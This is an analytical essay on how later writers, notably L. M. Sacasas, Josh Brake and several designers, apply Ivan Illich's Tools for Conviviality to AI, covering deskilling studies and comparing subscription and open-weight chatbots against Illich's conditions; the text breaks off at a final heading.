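# How later writers apply Ivan Illich to AI and the governance of technology

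## What Illich argued about tools and their limits

Ivan Illich (1926–2002) was an Austrian Catholic priest and social critic who wrote short, combative books in the 1970s on schools, transport, medicine and work. He served as a parish priest in New York and as vice-rector of the Catholic University of Puerto Rico, and he left the active priesthood in 1969 after the Vatican investigated his orthodoxy, as his former collaborator Santos recalls in *Ivan Illich and I* (2026). Most of those books examine a single institution, but *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) sets out the general theory, and later writers about AI and computing draw mostly on it.

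Illich argued that every enterprise has a natural scale. When it grows past a certain point on that scale, it first frustrates the purpose it was designed for and then becomes a danger to society. He called all such enterprises "tools", a word he used very broadly to include drills, syringes, cars, power stations, factories, school curricula, marriage laws and the systems that produce "education", "health" or "decisions". In *Illich as Revolutionary*, an excerpt from an intellectual biography, Cayley explains that Illich chose the word for a practical reason, because "technology" sounds like a fate, whereas anybody can imagine retooling.

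The philosopher Carl Mitcham, who wrote the most detailed commentary on the book, thinks Illich's definition of tools is too broad. In *Tools for Conviviality: Argument, Insight, Influence*, Mitcham (1991) objects that machines and institutions go wrong in different ways. To understand a machine, we examine its energy supply and controls, whereas for a hospital or a ministry we examine the number of people involved and the lines of command. The same problem arises with AI, because the word can mean a program on a laptop, the company that sells it or the data centres behind it.

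### Medicine and the two thresholds

Illich's worked example is medicine. He wrote that around 1913, a patient with one of the standard diseases recognised at the time first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a medical graduate. This is the first threshold, which Illich called a "watershed". Its benefits were easy to measure. Clean water cut infant deaths from diarrhoea, quinine controlled malaria, and cheap devices such as toothbrushes and condoms spread widely.

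By the mid-1950s, in Illich's account, medicine had crossed the second threshold and was creating new kinds of illness. He pointed to drug-resistant microbes, genetic damage from prenatal X-rays, and the large sums spent on prolonging the lives of people attached to machines. He also objected that the profession now shut out the mothers, aunts and neighbours who had once nursed the sick and sat with the dying. Later, in *Medical Nemesis*, he called this counterproductivity. Mitcham (2023), in *Postscript*, quotes the passage in which Illich distinguishes it from two ideas in economics, declining marginal utility (each extra unit helps less) and negative externality (the costs fall on somebody else). A counterproductive institution prevents its clients from getting what they came for, because its output leaves them unable to act for themselves.

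An obvious objection is that life expectancy in rich countries kept rising for decades after 1955, partly because treatment improved for conditions such as heart disease. Illich partly conceded this in advance. He wrote that modern medicine was helping more children in poor countries survive into adolescence and more women survive their pregnancies, and he placed these gains after the second threshold. But he treated the resulting population growth as a harm and predicted that feeding the hungry would make starvation worse by 1985. World food output instead grew faster than population. In Commonweal's *The Errant Pilgrim* (2026), the physician Ronald W. Dworkin credits Illich with noticing trends that most doctors missed, but thinks he often overstated his case. Dworkin agrees only to a degree with Illich's claim that sanitation and other changes in living conditions had done far more for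 health than doctors had, and adds that doctors played an important part in those changes.

Illich replied that the exact years don't matter. That answers a dispute over dates, but the objection is about direction. Mitcham defends the example by listing hospital infections, resistant bacteria and surgical complications. He suggests, only as a possibility, that more than half of medicine's effort may now go into problems that medicine created. Even if that is true, medicine could still be saving far more lives than it harms.

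Cayley has a better defence. He takes the test of the second threshold to be "autonomous action", meaning whether a tool lets people pursue their own ends or reshapes those ends to suit the tool. On that reading, longer lives don't refute Illich, since people can live longer and still lose the competence to give birth, nurse a relative or die at home. I think this rescues only part of the argument. Illich also described the second threshold in terms of the physical well-being of the largest number of people, and by that measure he seems to have been wrong about 1955. The remaining claim is about dependence, and Illich himself wrote that society has no quantitative standard for adding up losses of that kind. Clinical records can show when a treatment began to work, but no comparable record shows when an institution began to disable its clients, and anyone who claims that AI has crossed its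 second threshold faces the same difficulty.

### What makes a tool convivial

Illich chose "convivial" against the advice of friends, knowing that English readers would think of tipsy good cheer. He meant something more austere, "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence", and he applied the word to tools rather than to people. Illich required that anybody be able to use a convivial tool easily, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they have chosen. One person's use does not stop another from using it equally, and nobody needs a certificate to use it or has to use it. It also lets users express their own meaning in what they do. An industrial tool is the opposite, because its designers decide what other people may want and expect from it.

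Illich's favourite example of a convivial tool is the telephone. Anyone with a coin can ring the person of their choice and do business, declare love or pick a quarrel, and no bureaucrat can define what they say. His other examples include the alphabet, the printing press, the public library and the Mexican street market. Illich concluded that conviviality does not depend on how advanced a tool is. Mitcham doubts that this fits the rest of the book. A hammer takes both its energy and its guidance from the person holding it, a power saw takes only the guidance, and Illich's jet pilot merely follows data that a computer has processed. This analysis suggests that older tools are more convivial, though Mitcham allows that personal computers may restore some of the individual control that steam-driven industry took away.

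Illich offered the conditions as guidelines for a society's tools as a whole. He wanted a balance between tools that enable people and tools that create the demands they then satisfy. He did not want to ban every tool that fails the conditions, since trains must run on tracks and telephone networks need central administration.

He sorted the ways of losing that balance under six headings:

- Biological degradation: production ruins the physical environment in which human beings evolved.
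- Radical monopoly: one type of product takes over a need so completely that people can no longer meet it by their own efforts, as cars did to walking in Los Angeles, whatever the make.
- Overprogramming: people need ever more instruction to live among their tools, and learn less from their own doing.
- Polarization: power gathers in a few hands, while goods that have become necessities cost more than most people can pay.
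- Obsolescence: compulsory innovation comes so fast that custom, law and precedent stop being any guide.
- Frustration: a tool defeats its own purpose, often at a level of power well below the one at which it threatens survival.

In housing, several of these imbalances work together. Mexico set building standards to protect buyers from shoddy construction. A man building his own house in his spare time could not meet them, and the rent for an industrially built home exceeded the entire income of 80 percent of people. In Massachusetts, Illich reported, owners had built or taken full charge of building 32 percent of one-family homes in 1945 but only 11 percent in 1970. Tools and materials for self-builders had improved, but codes, unions and mortgage rules had become obstacles. He called the result modernized poverty, in which people lack power over their circumstances and have also lost the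 means to fend for themselves. He also insisted that fixing one imbalance does not fix the others, since even clean, equally shared electricity could support a radical monopoly.

### Why a change of owner is not enough

Illich argued that certain tools are destructive whether they belong to the Mafia, stockholders, a foreign company, the state or a workers' commune. His examples were multilane highway networks, strip mines, long-range broadcasting transmitters and compulsory school systems. Much of the left in 1973 held instead that industry did harm because the wrong people owned it. Illich thought that as long as people condemned Ford only for making Ford rich, they would go on believing that the same factory could make the public rich. A highway cuts off people on foot just as much under public ownership. He thought free public provision might even make matters worse, because a government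 could then treat anyone who declined the service as disloyal.

Illich ranked ownership second, after the question of which tools anybody can control in the public interest, but he did not dismiss it. He wrote that public ownership of the means of production needed a further public decision about what structure of tools is tolerable, and that retooling would remain a pious dream without socialist ideals of justice. He also claimed only that "certain tools" are destructive whoever owns them, so a critic has to show that a given tool is one of them. Illich himself sorts tools inconsistently, since he lists long-range transmitters among the destructive ones but says one page earlier that a convivial society need not rule out television.

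### Who sets the limits

Illich argued that some tools must stay within limits, but he refused to let experts set them. He thought scientists could measure whether an activity threatens one of the balances on which life depends, but could not determine what people ought to put up with. He predicted that experts left in charge would set each limit just below the level at which the public complains too loudly. The worst outcome he could imagine, which he called "managerial fascism", was a bureaucracy that rationed everything at the last point before collapse and so kept industrial society running at its highest endurable output. He was nearly as wary of an organised anti-growth elite, which he expected to become the managers' pawn.

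Illich still saw a role for research. Counterfoil research, as he called it, would detect early signs of harm in a tool, identify the people it hurts first and present the findings to the public. Ordinary citizens would then make the decision. In the chapter "Recovery", Illich names three obstacles to their doing so: an exaggerated faith in science, a language that turns activities into commodities ("I want to learn" becomes "I want to get an education"), and a loss of confidence in legal and political procedure. He warned against confusing data for a possible decision with the decision itself. He expected that the computer would soon be used to define at every turn what the growth of tools required, unless people recovered their own procedures for deciding.

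Illich took the common law as his model. He separated existing laws, which he thought industry had thoroughly corrupted, from the formal procedure that produces them. Precedent ties each decision to a community's past, and adversary hearings let a citizen face a corporation as an equal in a dispute over a single fact or principle. He noted that most constitutions do not prevent a legislature from limiting productivity, professional monopoly or efficiency. He mostly accepted the objection that judges and legislators share the growth mentality. He admitted that an exceptional lawyer would probably lose, but thought the lawyer could use the courtroom to make the case for such limits.

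"Political Inversion", the last chapter, explains how Illich thought a majority could form in favour of limits. He expected people with unrelated grievances to agree on one particular limit without converting to a philosophy of limits, much as childless taxpayers, religious parents and opponents of compulsion might all vote to cut back the schools. In ordinary times such a vote would only trim the institution and make it more secure. Larger change would require a general loss of faith in industry, as sudden as the Wall Street crash, and small groups had to prepare for that moment by learning to state clearly what they wanted and what they could do without. He thought the crisis was very near. More than fifty years later it has not come in the form he described, and Cayley concedes that politics was never reorganised around the choice of tools. Illich's account of how anyone would win a decision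 to set limits depends heavily on this forecast, although the case for deciding limits by public procedure does not.

### From tools to systems

Later in life Illich doubted that "tool" was still the right word. He began to speak of an "age of systems" in which people had been "swallowed by the system", according to P2P Foundation's *Ivan Illich on the Transition Towards an Age of Systems*. He reasoned that a tool implies a user distinct from it, such as a carpenter who can pick up a hammer and put it down again. A system, in his later sense, absorbs its users as parts of itself, so they cannot stand outside it.

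The sharpness of this break is debatable. In November 1993 Illich travelled to Bordeaux to honour Jacques Ellul, the French theorist of technological society, and said that Ellul's work had helped him in the 1960s to identify the threshold at which projects such as education and medicine "absorb, conceptually and physically, the client into the tool". This suggests that he had been pursuing the later idea all along. His friend Jean Robert, whom Mitcham quotes in the same essay, saw a rupture that made the earlier concepts obsolete. Robert held that tools are compatible with freedom only if people can both take them up and put them down, which requires strict limits on their power, size and number. The 1973 text gives some support to continuity, since a radical monopoly is already a tool that nobody can put down. But the victims of a radical monopoly still know what they have lost, like the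 pedestrian in Los Angeles who wants to walk and cannot, while someone inside a system may no longer have any purpose that the system did not supply.

Illich's later view that people can no longer stand outside their tools seriously complicates any attempt to apply his 1973 book, *Tools for Conviviality*, to AI. The book's conditions for a convivial tool presuppose a person who has a purpose of their own and can stop using the tool. They fit someone who opens a chatbot to draft a letter and then closes it. They fit much less well where a bank or an employer makes decisions with a model that the applicant never chose to use, or where people have come to form their questions around what a model will answer. Illich's remedy has the same problem, because citizens who vote or sue to limit a tool must be able to look at it from outside. If his later view is right without qualification, nobody is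 left to carry out his earlier programme. A writer who relies on the 1973 book therefore has to show that people can still stop using AI, or that they could if the law protected their right to.

Later writers have used the book in three main ways. Critics such as L. M. Sacasas use it to question what AI is for. Designers treat its conditions as a brief for building convivial AI. Degrowth writers, who want rich countries to plan a fair reduction in production and resource use, draw on it to argue for less computing.

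## L. M. Sacasas and the question of what AI is for

L. M. Sacasas, who directs a Christian study centre in Gainesville, Florida, has written about technology since around 2010, first on a blog and now in a newsletter called The Convivial Society. He told Sam Pressler, in *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, that the newsletter's title honours both Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* and Ellul's *The Technological Society*. He said he means the convivial society as the opposite of the technological one. On AI, he asks what it is good for people to do, whether or not a machine can do it better.

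Sacasas's question about what AI is for comes out of his reading of Illich. In *The Skill of Hospitality*, he thinks that interpreters sometimes miss the ethic underlying Illich's attack on institutions. Illich worried as much about what Sacasas calls a "great social deskilling", the loss of people's capacity to care for one another, as about workers losing their trades. Neighbours who nurse one another or help bury each other's dead acquire a shared history, which makes them likelier to turn to each other again. Once nursing homes and undertakers do this work, those occasions disappear and the ties weaken. Sacasas takes the remedy from a 1996 radio conversation in which Illich told former California governor Jerry Brown that if he had to tie hope to one word, it would be hospitality.

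This account leaves out who did the caring. Wives and daughters who had little say had done much of the work that institutions took over, and a nursing home could give them more freedom. Sacasas can still be right about the lost ties, but the burden on these women makes the older arrangement a poor standard for judging the new one.

His everyday example of a disabling tool is satellite navigation. It makes each trip easier, but after enough trips the driver can't cross their own town without it. A map and compass take some skill to use, and using them builds that skill.

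### Good intentions in Mexico and Silicon Valley

In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a post called "The Intelligence Age". He predicted that everyone would eventually have a personal team of virtual experts and every child a virtual tutor. He thought superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away. He also warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource, fought over by nations and used mostly by the rich. Sacasas replied with an essay, "To Hell With Good Intentions, Silicon Valley Edition".

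He borrowed the title from a speech that Illich gave in 1968 to American students who were about to spend a summer volunteering in Mexico. Illich knew people like them well because he had founded a centre in Cuernavaca in 1961 that trained North American priests for work in Latin America. Cayley places the speech in Chicago, but the headnote on a common copy gives the location as Cuernavaca.

Illich accepted that the students meant well, but he objected that most of them could not speak with the villagers and would end up talking to the few Mexicans who resembled themselves. They would act as salesmen for an American way of life that the villagers had no chance of sharing. The volunteers might learn that they should never have come, but only after harming the villagers. He invited them to come and look, climb the mountains and study, but told them "do not come to help". He said that anyone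 determined to work with the poor should at least choose poor people who could tell them to go to hell.

Sacasas compares people who build AI to do good with the student volunteers. Both groups set out to help people they have mostly never met, and both bring their own picture of a good life. The promise of a tutor for every child, for instance, rests on a judgement about what children lack that neither the children nor their teachers made. He fears that the help will produce modernized poverty, the mix of powerlessness and lost skill that Illich saw in housing. A tenant who uses a chatbot to write to the landlord gets a better letter today, but if they never learn to write one themselves, they will depend on whatever the chatbot's owner charges or permits. Sacasas ends by questioning the developers directly and demanding that they listen.

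He thinks this dependence began before AI. In an earlier essay, *Render Unto the Machine*, he argued that machines replace people most easily where institutions have already made people work like machines. He had spent a couple of hours being passed around a credit card company's customer service. Some of the human agents followed their script so closely that they might as well have been automated, until one took responsibility for the problem. If he is right, schools, offices and call centres created much of the opportunity for AI, and very little may be lost by automating the script. His advice was to let the machine have everything already "stamped with its spirit" and to keep the rest.

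### Who invited AI?

The analogy has an obvious weakness, because nobody in the villages had asked for the volunteers, whereas many people seek out AI and pay for it. Their reasons may be ones Illich would respect. In *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, Brake considers the argument that AI lets people carry out ideas they lacked the means to realise. One reader who commented on The Convivial Society called the technology "delicious" and said that it widened what seemed possible, but suspected that this individual experience might hide a collective harm. Customers who dislike a chatbot can also cancel their subscription, a way of refusing that the Mexican villagers did not have.

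Sacasas's best reply is that choice narrows once institutions adopt the tool. *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* describes how Ohio State University required AI use as part of an "AI Fluency" initiative and Purdue University made "AI competency" a condition of graduating. Sacasas calls this manufactured inevitability, meaning that people with power announce that everyone will have to use AI and then arrange matters so that everyone does. In *Do Not Resign From Life* (2026), he cites a New Yorker writer's account of school laptops that came with Google's Gemini already installed. When the writer's sixth-grade daughter starts an essay, a prompt offers to help her write it, and the prompts come back after she dismisses them.

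These cases differ in how much choice they remove. Sacasas was annoyed to find Gmail summarising his messages, but he could look through the settings for a way to turn the feature off, whereas a Purdue student can't opt out of a degree requirement. A requirement to use AI plainly violates Illich's rule that nobody should have to use a convivial tool. The rule applies less clearly to an unwanted default, although a default that returns every time a child rejects it comes close to pressure. The analogy with the volunteers is therefore strongest for students, employees and others who answer to an institution, and weak for an adult who opens a chatbot at home.

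Refusing AI may not protect people from it. Sacasas quotes the writer Marc Watkins, who says that students who never touch AI still watch classmates do homework with it and wonder whether their own skills matter. Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University, reported that after two years of conversations about AI, professors had begun to speak of sadness, and students did too. Sacasas concludes from such reports that "the arc of AI bends toward demoralization", though he calls the evidence anecdotal and grants exceptions. People's distress at a new technology also can't settle whether they should have it, since hand-loom weavers had good reason to be demoralised by machines that made cloth cheaper for everyone else.

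### Things worth doing badly

Sacasas answers the demoralised student by arguing that a machine's ability to do something is no reason for people to stop doing it. The swallow-tailed kite still flies, though aircraft fly faster and farther. He thinks people should think, write and exercise judgement because doing so makes them happy. If they do these things only to prove that humans are special, they could lose that reason when the next model is released. He made the same point to Pressler with the example of a child who makes a rough drawing of the living room. No sensible parent would tell the child that an image generator could have done it better.

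This is a good argument, partly because it doesn't depend on finding something that AI will never do. Many critics have based human dignity on a particular ability and then had to choose a different one. But the argument works best where the value of an activity lies in doing it. Sacasas likes G. K. Chesterton's line that anything worth doing is worth doing badly, which is true of drawing but not of surgery, where the patient's interest is in the result.

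That leaves a large class of work that satisfies the person doing it and also matters to someone else, such as medicine, teaching, translation and programming. Giving it all to machines would deprive people of the satisfactions Sacasas describes, but reserving it for people could leave patients and pupils worse off. He offers no rule for choosing between the two. In these occupations, much depends on the factual question of whether people who work with AI lose the competence to work without it.

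### Evidence on lost competence

Voss finds a reason to expect such a loss in the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. Bainbridge pointed out that operators stop practising whatever the machine takes over, so their skill decays, but the system still relies on them when something goes wrong. The first generation of operators can cope because they learned the job by hand, which their successors never did.

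The most striking evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent after.

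A fall of six percentage points in a few months would be serious, and it is the kind of dependence Illich described, since it shows up only when the tool is absent. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients or the workload may also have changed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. Nor can the study show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

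Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment in which they asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted programmers finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who had it write the code, though they chose their own approach and may have been keener to learn.

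HackerNoon's *The Illich Test for AI* cites a widely repeated figure from an MIT Media Lab study of essay writing, in which 83 percent of the people who wrote with ChatGPT could not quote their own essay minutes later. The blogger concludes that removing the effort removes the learning. The figure represents 15 out of 18 people. It suggests that they paid little attention to the text, but it does not show that they had become worse writers.

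Other experiments have found that AI can protect or even build skill when its designers make the learner do the work. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) followed nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. A second version of the chatbot withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had prepared. Students who used it did far better in practice than those without AI, and about as well on the exam. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a trial with 194 Harvard physics students, who learned more than twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-taught class on the same material, and in less time. The tests came straight after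 the lessons, so the trial provides little evidence of what the students retained.

Sacasas is right, on this evidence, that people can lose competence or fail to gain it while their work appears to improve. A school that saw only the Turkish students' practice scores, and set no exam without AI, would have missed the problem. But the results count against treating the loss as a property of AI as such. They fit better with a line of Illich's that Sacasas quotes, that people need "new tools to work with rather than tools that 'work' for them". None of the experiments measured the social deskilling at the centre of Sacasas's reading, so they don't show whether people who consult a chatbot become less able to comfort or rely on one another.

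### Training perception and setting limits

In June 2026 Sacasas took a harder line. In *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious* (2026), he compared AI's role in society to that of the unconscious. Six days later, in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), he drew on the later Illich's distinction between tools and systems to argue that AI is an environment, which changes even people who use it carefully. He wrote that using AI with care and intention is "beside the point" and that confidence in one's own vigilance probably makes things worse. His evidence came from a reader at a company of 600,000 people, who thought that the most careful teams were losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one, and a computer scientist who had noticed changes in his own judgement. Sacasas called this evidence anecdotal. Experiments on learning suggest otherwise, at least for AI tutors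 designed to make students think.

Sacasas recommends asceticism, meaning disciplined training of the senses and attention. Illich had come to ask how tools affect people's perception, and thought friendship required recovering the senses. A reader of The Convivial Society pointed out that if AI deforms even the most disciplined user, training can't help, and if training does help, people can learn to use AI wisely after all. Sacasas could answer that the discipline consists in knowing when to refuse, but the reader had anticipated this and replied that knowing what to refuse, and when, is a large part of using something wisely. Another reader noted that a small AI program that runs on one computer and does one job is still a tool in the ordinary sense. Sacasas's claim is more convincing for a model built into a person's email, school and workplace than for such a program.

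Refusal by individuals is also far from what Illich demanded in 1973, when he wanted citizens to set limits on tools through law and politics. Sacasas knows this side of Illich. In a 2019 passage reproduced in Carrigan's *Ivan Illich on the myth of limits* (2019), Sacasas credits Illich with challenging the modern "myth of limitlessness". In *The Skill of Hospitality*, he quotes Illich's warning that tools which escape political control will end up under technocratic management after some disaster. On 5 September 2026, the day after the centenary of Illich's birth, Sacasas (2026) posted a passage from *Tools for Conviviality* in which Illich lists the ways growing mass production can destroy a society and concludes that corporate endeavours which threaten society in this way "cannot be tolerated", whoever owns them. Sacasas added no comment, and the passage does not mention AI, so applying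 it to AI companies is left to the reader. That week, the magazine Letras Libres explicitly connected Illich to AI when it introduced a centenary essay by the Mexican poet Javier Sicilia, *Iván Illich, una clave de lectura* (2026), as a chance to reread Illich in a time of AI and transhumanism.

Sacasas's proposals are smaller in scale. He asks developers to listen and everyone else to find the courage to refuse, and he admires the Amish, who decide together which technologies to allow. He told Pressler that he isn't sure it is his place to imagine the answers, and that most people lack the kind of community that makes the Amish approach possible. This modesty has support from Illich, who told Brown in his last years that if any political life remained possible in a technological world, it would have to begin with friendship.

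But Sacasas's own account of why AI spreads shows why courage won't be enough. He blames the rhetoric of inevitability and the logic of an arms race and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is safest for itself and all end up worse off. A university that drops its AI requirement while its rivals keep theirs may lose applicants and funding, even if its president is brave. The usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma is a rule that binds everyone, and Illich's programme was meant to produce such rules. For example, a law that barred universities from making AI use a condition of graduation would protect students who want to refuse AI without taking it away from the others.

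## Whether AI can be built as a convivial tool

In the Turkish mathematics experiment, an ordinary chatbot lowered students' exam results, but a more carefully designed version did not. Designers who draw on Illich can point to differences like this. They accept much of the criticism of today's AI, but they blame the way companies build and distribute it and think people could build it differently.

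A few groups have already built AI as a convivial tool. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its data and code. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, argues that these people own their tools and could not have rented them. The cassava farmer comes close to Illich's ideal user, who uses a tool for their own purpose, without anyone's permission, and can put it away afterwards.

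The German sustainability researcher André Reichel sketched a specification for convivial AI in *Artificial Intelligence as Convivial Technology* (2019). He wanted an application to run on a single long-lived device, perhaps a smartphone, with very little energy and only an occasional internet connection, and ideally to keep working through a major network failure. Its makers would plan the software, the hardware and the supply of energy and metals together, so that a region could repair the device and recycle its materials. He judged that the AI of 2019 was not convivial. He also asked how AI might help a neighbourhood organise its own transport without commercial ride-sharing or public buses, but did not explain how it would improve on using a telephone and a noticeboard.

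### Designing for conviviality

In 1974 the engineer Lee Felsenstein wrote plans for a cheap computer terminal and subtitled them "A Convivial Cybernetic Device", as Dig Archive's *The Tom Swift Terminal* records. In *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, the computer scientists Quinton and Stefani quote his later view that technology should be "understandable, approachable, repairable and usable by ordinary people".

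Quinton and Stefani want their own discipline to take up "designing for conviviality". They offer it as a research agenda because they don't think anyone has a method for it yet. Software designers already practise value-sensitive design, in which they choose values such as privacy at the start and build them in. Quinton and Stefani object that this practice lacks a picture of the good society and a list of the ways technology can threaten it, both of which they take from Illich.

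Their most concrete proposal concerns office workflow software, which assigns tasks to staff as if they were extra processors. They would let workers undo or interrupt any automated step, ask the system why it took that step, and learn the procedure from it. Staff should also be able to disconnect the system altogether without harm to themselves or the people they serve. This demanding test directly addresses the loss of skill. A hospital that applied it to AI in colonoscopy would have to check regularly that its doctors could still find growths without the AI.

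Other designers care most about who takes part. Cibin, Bonini and Teli (2023), in *Participatory Design and Critical Media Studies*, propose "Convivial Participatory Design", in which users help shape a platform from the start and designers control its scale. They ask whether a platform supports self-expression, limits inequalities of power and strengthens ties within communities. Facebook does badly on all three. Covid19italia.help, a mutual-aid site that activists set up during the pandemic, published its code and data so that people in other countries could copy it, but it relied heavily on technical experts. Commonfare.net involved its users in the design, but it had to serve several countries and did less for local ties. Only Grassroots Radio, a project for community radio stations in isolated areas, does well on all three criteria.

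None of the four platforms is an AI system, and Cibin and colleagues had already studied or worked with most of them. Their comparison still suggests a difficulty for AI, because the platform that did best was also the most local. A Māori broadcaster can meet with the people whose voices it records, but nobody has shown how users of a general-purpose chatbot could help design it in the same way.

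### From control to relationships

Calvo and Peters (2025), in *Convivial Conversational Agents*, shift the emphasis from the user's control of a tool to the tool's effect on relationships. They work on conversational software for dementia care. Britain has nearly a million people with dementia, and one model of home support would need 25,000 case officers to reach them all, which they consider unaffordable. Software could do regular check-ups or respond first to an urgent need, but it might also contradict the family's advice, or carers might withdraw because they assume the software is enough. A study of the patient alone could miss these effects, so they ask designers to work with couples, families and communities. One of their examples is a set of mindfulness exercises for the Alexa voice assistant that people with early dementia do together with their carers.

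They also accept that the best answer may be more people, such as the community health workers in India and elsewhere who need less training than nurses and live among those they help. Illich admired China's "barefoot doctors" for similar reasons.

Their way of measuring success fits Illich less well. They recommend questionnaires from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that defines autonomy as acting willingly rather than having control. A patient who gladly follows the advice of a company's software would score well. Illich wrote that prisoners in rich countries often have more goods and services than their families, but have no say in how these are made. Such a prisoner might be content but would still lack what Illich called conviviality.

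Some later uses of "convivial" have begun to depart from Illich's meaning. Calvo and Peters trace the word to the Spanish *convivencia*, living together harmoniously. Illich did say he wanted to continue a discussion that had begun with the Spanish cognate, but he was describing tools and had ruled out the sociable sense of the word. The departure is clearer in a Wikipedia passage, reprinted by Dig Archive, that glosses Felsenstein's convivial design as "essentially 'friendly'". According to the same passage, Felsenstein thought a device became less useful to society as it became more complex, which has nothing to do with friendliness.

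Batra, Zunder and colleagues (2026) stretch the term more carefully in *Convivial Fabrication*. They interviewed woodworkers, fibre artists and metalworkers, and extended the term to cover how makers work with the properties of their material, such as the grain of wood. They also mention earlier research on AI as a convivial tool for marketing, which is an odd use because Illich contrasted convivial tools with those that create the demands they then satisfy.

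The slip matters for chatbots because companies can easily make them friendly. A curt program that its owner can alter and switch off is more convivial, in Illich's sense, than a charming one whose maker wants to keep people talking. Illich took from Thomas Aquinas the idea that austerity is part of friendship, because it rules out only pleasures that distract people from one another or damage their relations. It would probably rule out an AI companion that takes the place of an evening with friends.

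### Brake's objection and his remedy

Josh Brake, who teaches engineering, doubts that generative AI can be convivial. He accepts that someone who has never learned to program can now describe an idea and get a working prototype, which seems to fit Illich's wish for tools that let people enrich the world with the fruits of their vision.

Brake answers that Illich wrote of fruit, which takes work and patience to grow. He compares AI to a sealed factory, where the user puts in raw material, turns a crank and waits for the product. The user never gains the expertise that comes from failed attempts, so "you can produce and produce without ever growing yourself". Studies of skill loss give this some support. But Brake assumes that people ought to grow in the particular skill the machine replaces, whereas Illich asked whether the purpose was the user's own. A teacher who gets AI to write a program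 for seating plans is pursuing their own purpose, though they may have no wish to become a programmer and may spend the time saved on teaching.

Brake still sees some hope in software that people host themselves. A small computer in his attic, which cost about $100, runs several programs he uses every day. He often has to repair it, but no company can force an upgrade on him or shut down a program he likes. He calls such software the nearest digital equivalent of a hand tool. He thinks AI would have to move in this direction and become more legible, easier to adapt and narrower in scope, so that ordinary users could understand what it does.

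Self-hosting doesn't fit Brake's complaint very well, because it addresses control and his main worry is growth. A student who has a self-hosted model write an essay will learn as little as one who uses a model in a data centre.

### Illich's conditions applied to two chatbots

Purdue requires students to demonstrate AI competency to graduate. A student at a university with such a requirement can either subscribe to a company's chatbot or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run it on a home computer.

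The graphics card's memory largely determines which models will run. According to *Local LLM Hardware Guide 2026* (Ganglani, 2026), 8 gigabytes can hold a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 24 gigabytes can hold a compressed model with 32 billion, and a model with 70 billion needs at least 48 gigabytes. Suppose the student owns a 24-gigabyte card, which is already expensive.

The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. But the student can't run those models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the earlier Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly ninety times what the student's card can hold. So the home model will be a good deal weaker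 than the lag of three or four months suggests.

| Illich's condition | Subscription chatbot | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Anybody can use it easily | Met: it needs only a phone and ordinary language | Partly met: it needs costly hardware and some technical patience |
| People use it as often or as seldom as they like | Partly met: the company can cap use or withdraw a model | Met: the student's copy has no meter and does not expire |
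| The user chooses the purpose | Partly met: the company decides which requests to refuse | Met: the student can adjust the model or choose another |
| One person's use does not restrict another's | Partly met: customers share capacity that the company rations | Met: copying the file takes nothing from anyone |
| Nobody needs a certificate to use it | Met | Met |
| Nobody has to use it | Failed: the degree requires AI | Failed: the degree still requires AI |
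| Users express their own meaning | Partly met: they may write with its help or let it write for them | Partly met: for the same reason |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Illich considered the telephone open to anybody who could afford a coin, but an AI subscription costs more than that. A public library could remove much of the home model's disadvantage by running a good model for the whole town, and Illich himself called libraries convivial tools.

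The student's freedom to choose any purpose includes the freedom to commit fraud. Illich limited each person's freedom by everyone else's equal freedom, so a model that its owner could use to seriously harm others would not be convivial, even if the owner controlled it completely.

Freedom to adjust a model also falls short of the legibility Brake wants. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. None of sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full account of its data that the standard definition of open source requires. The student can change how such a model behaves but can't find out what data it was trained on. Some models are fully open, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2.

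The home model does better on the conditions about control and worse on ease of use. It makes no difference to obligation or expression, which matter most to Sacasas and Brake. A student who can choose which AI to use may still be required to use one, just as a Los Angeles driver can choose any make of car but still needs a car.

### Can people understand it?

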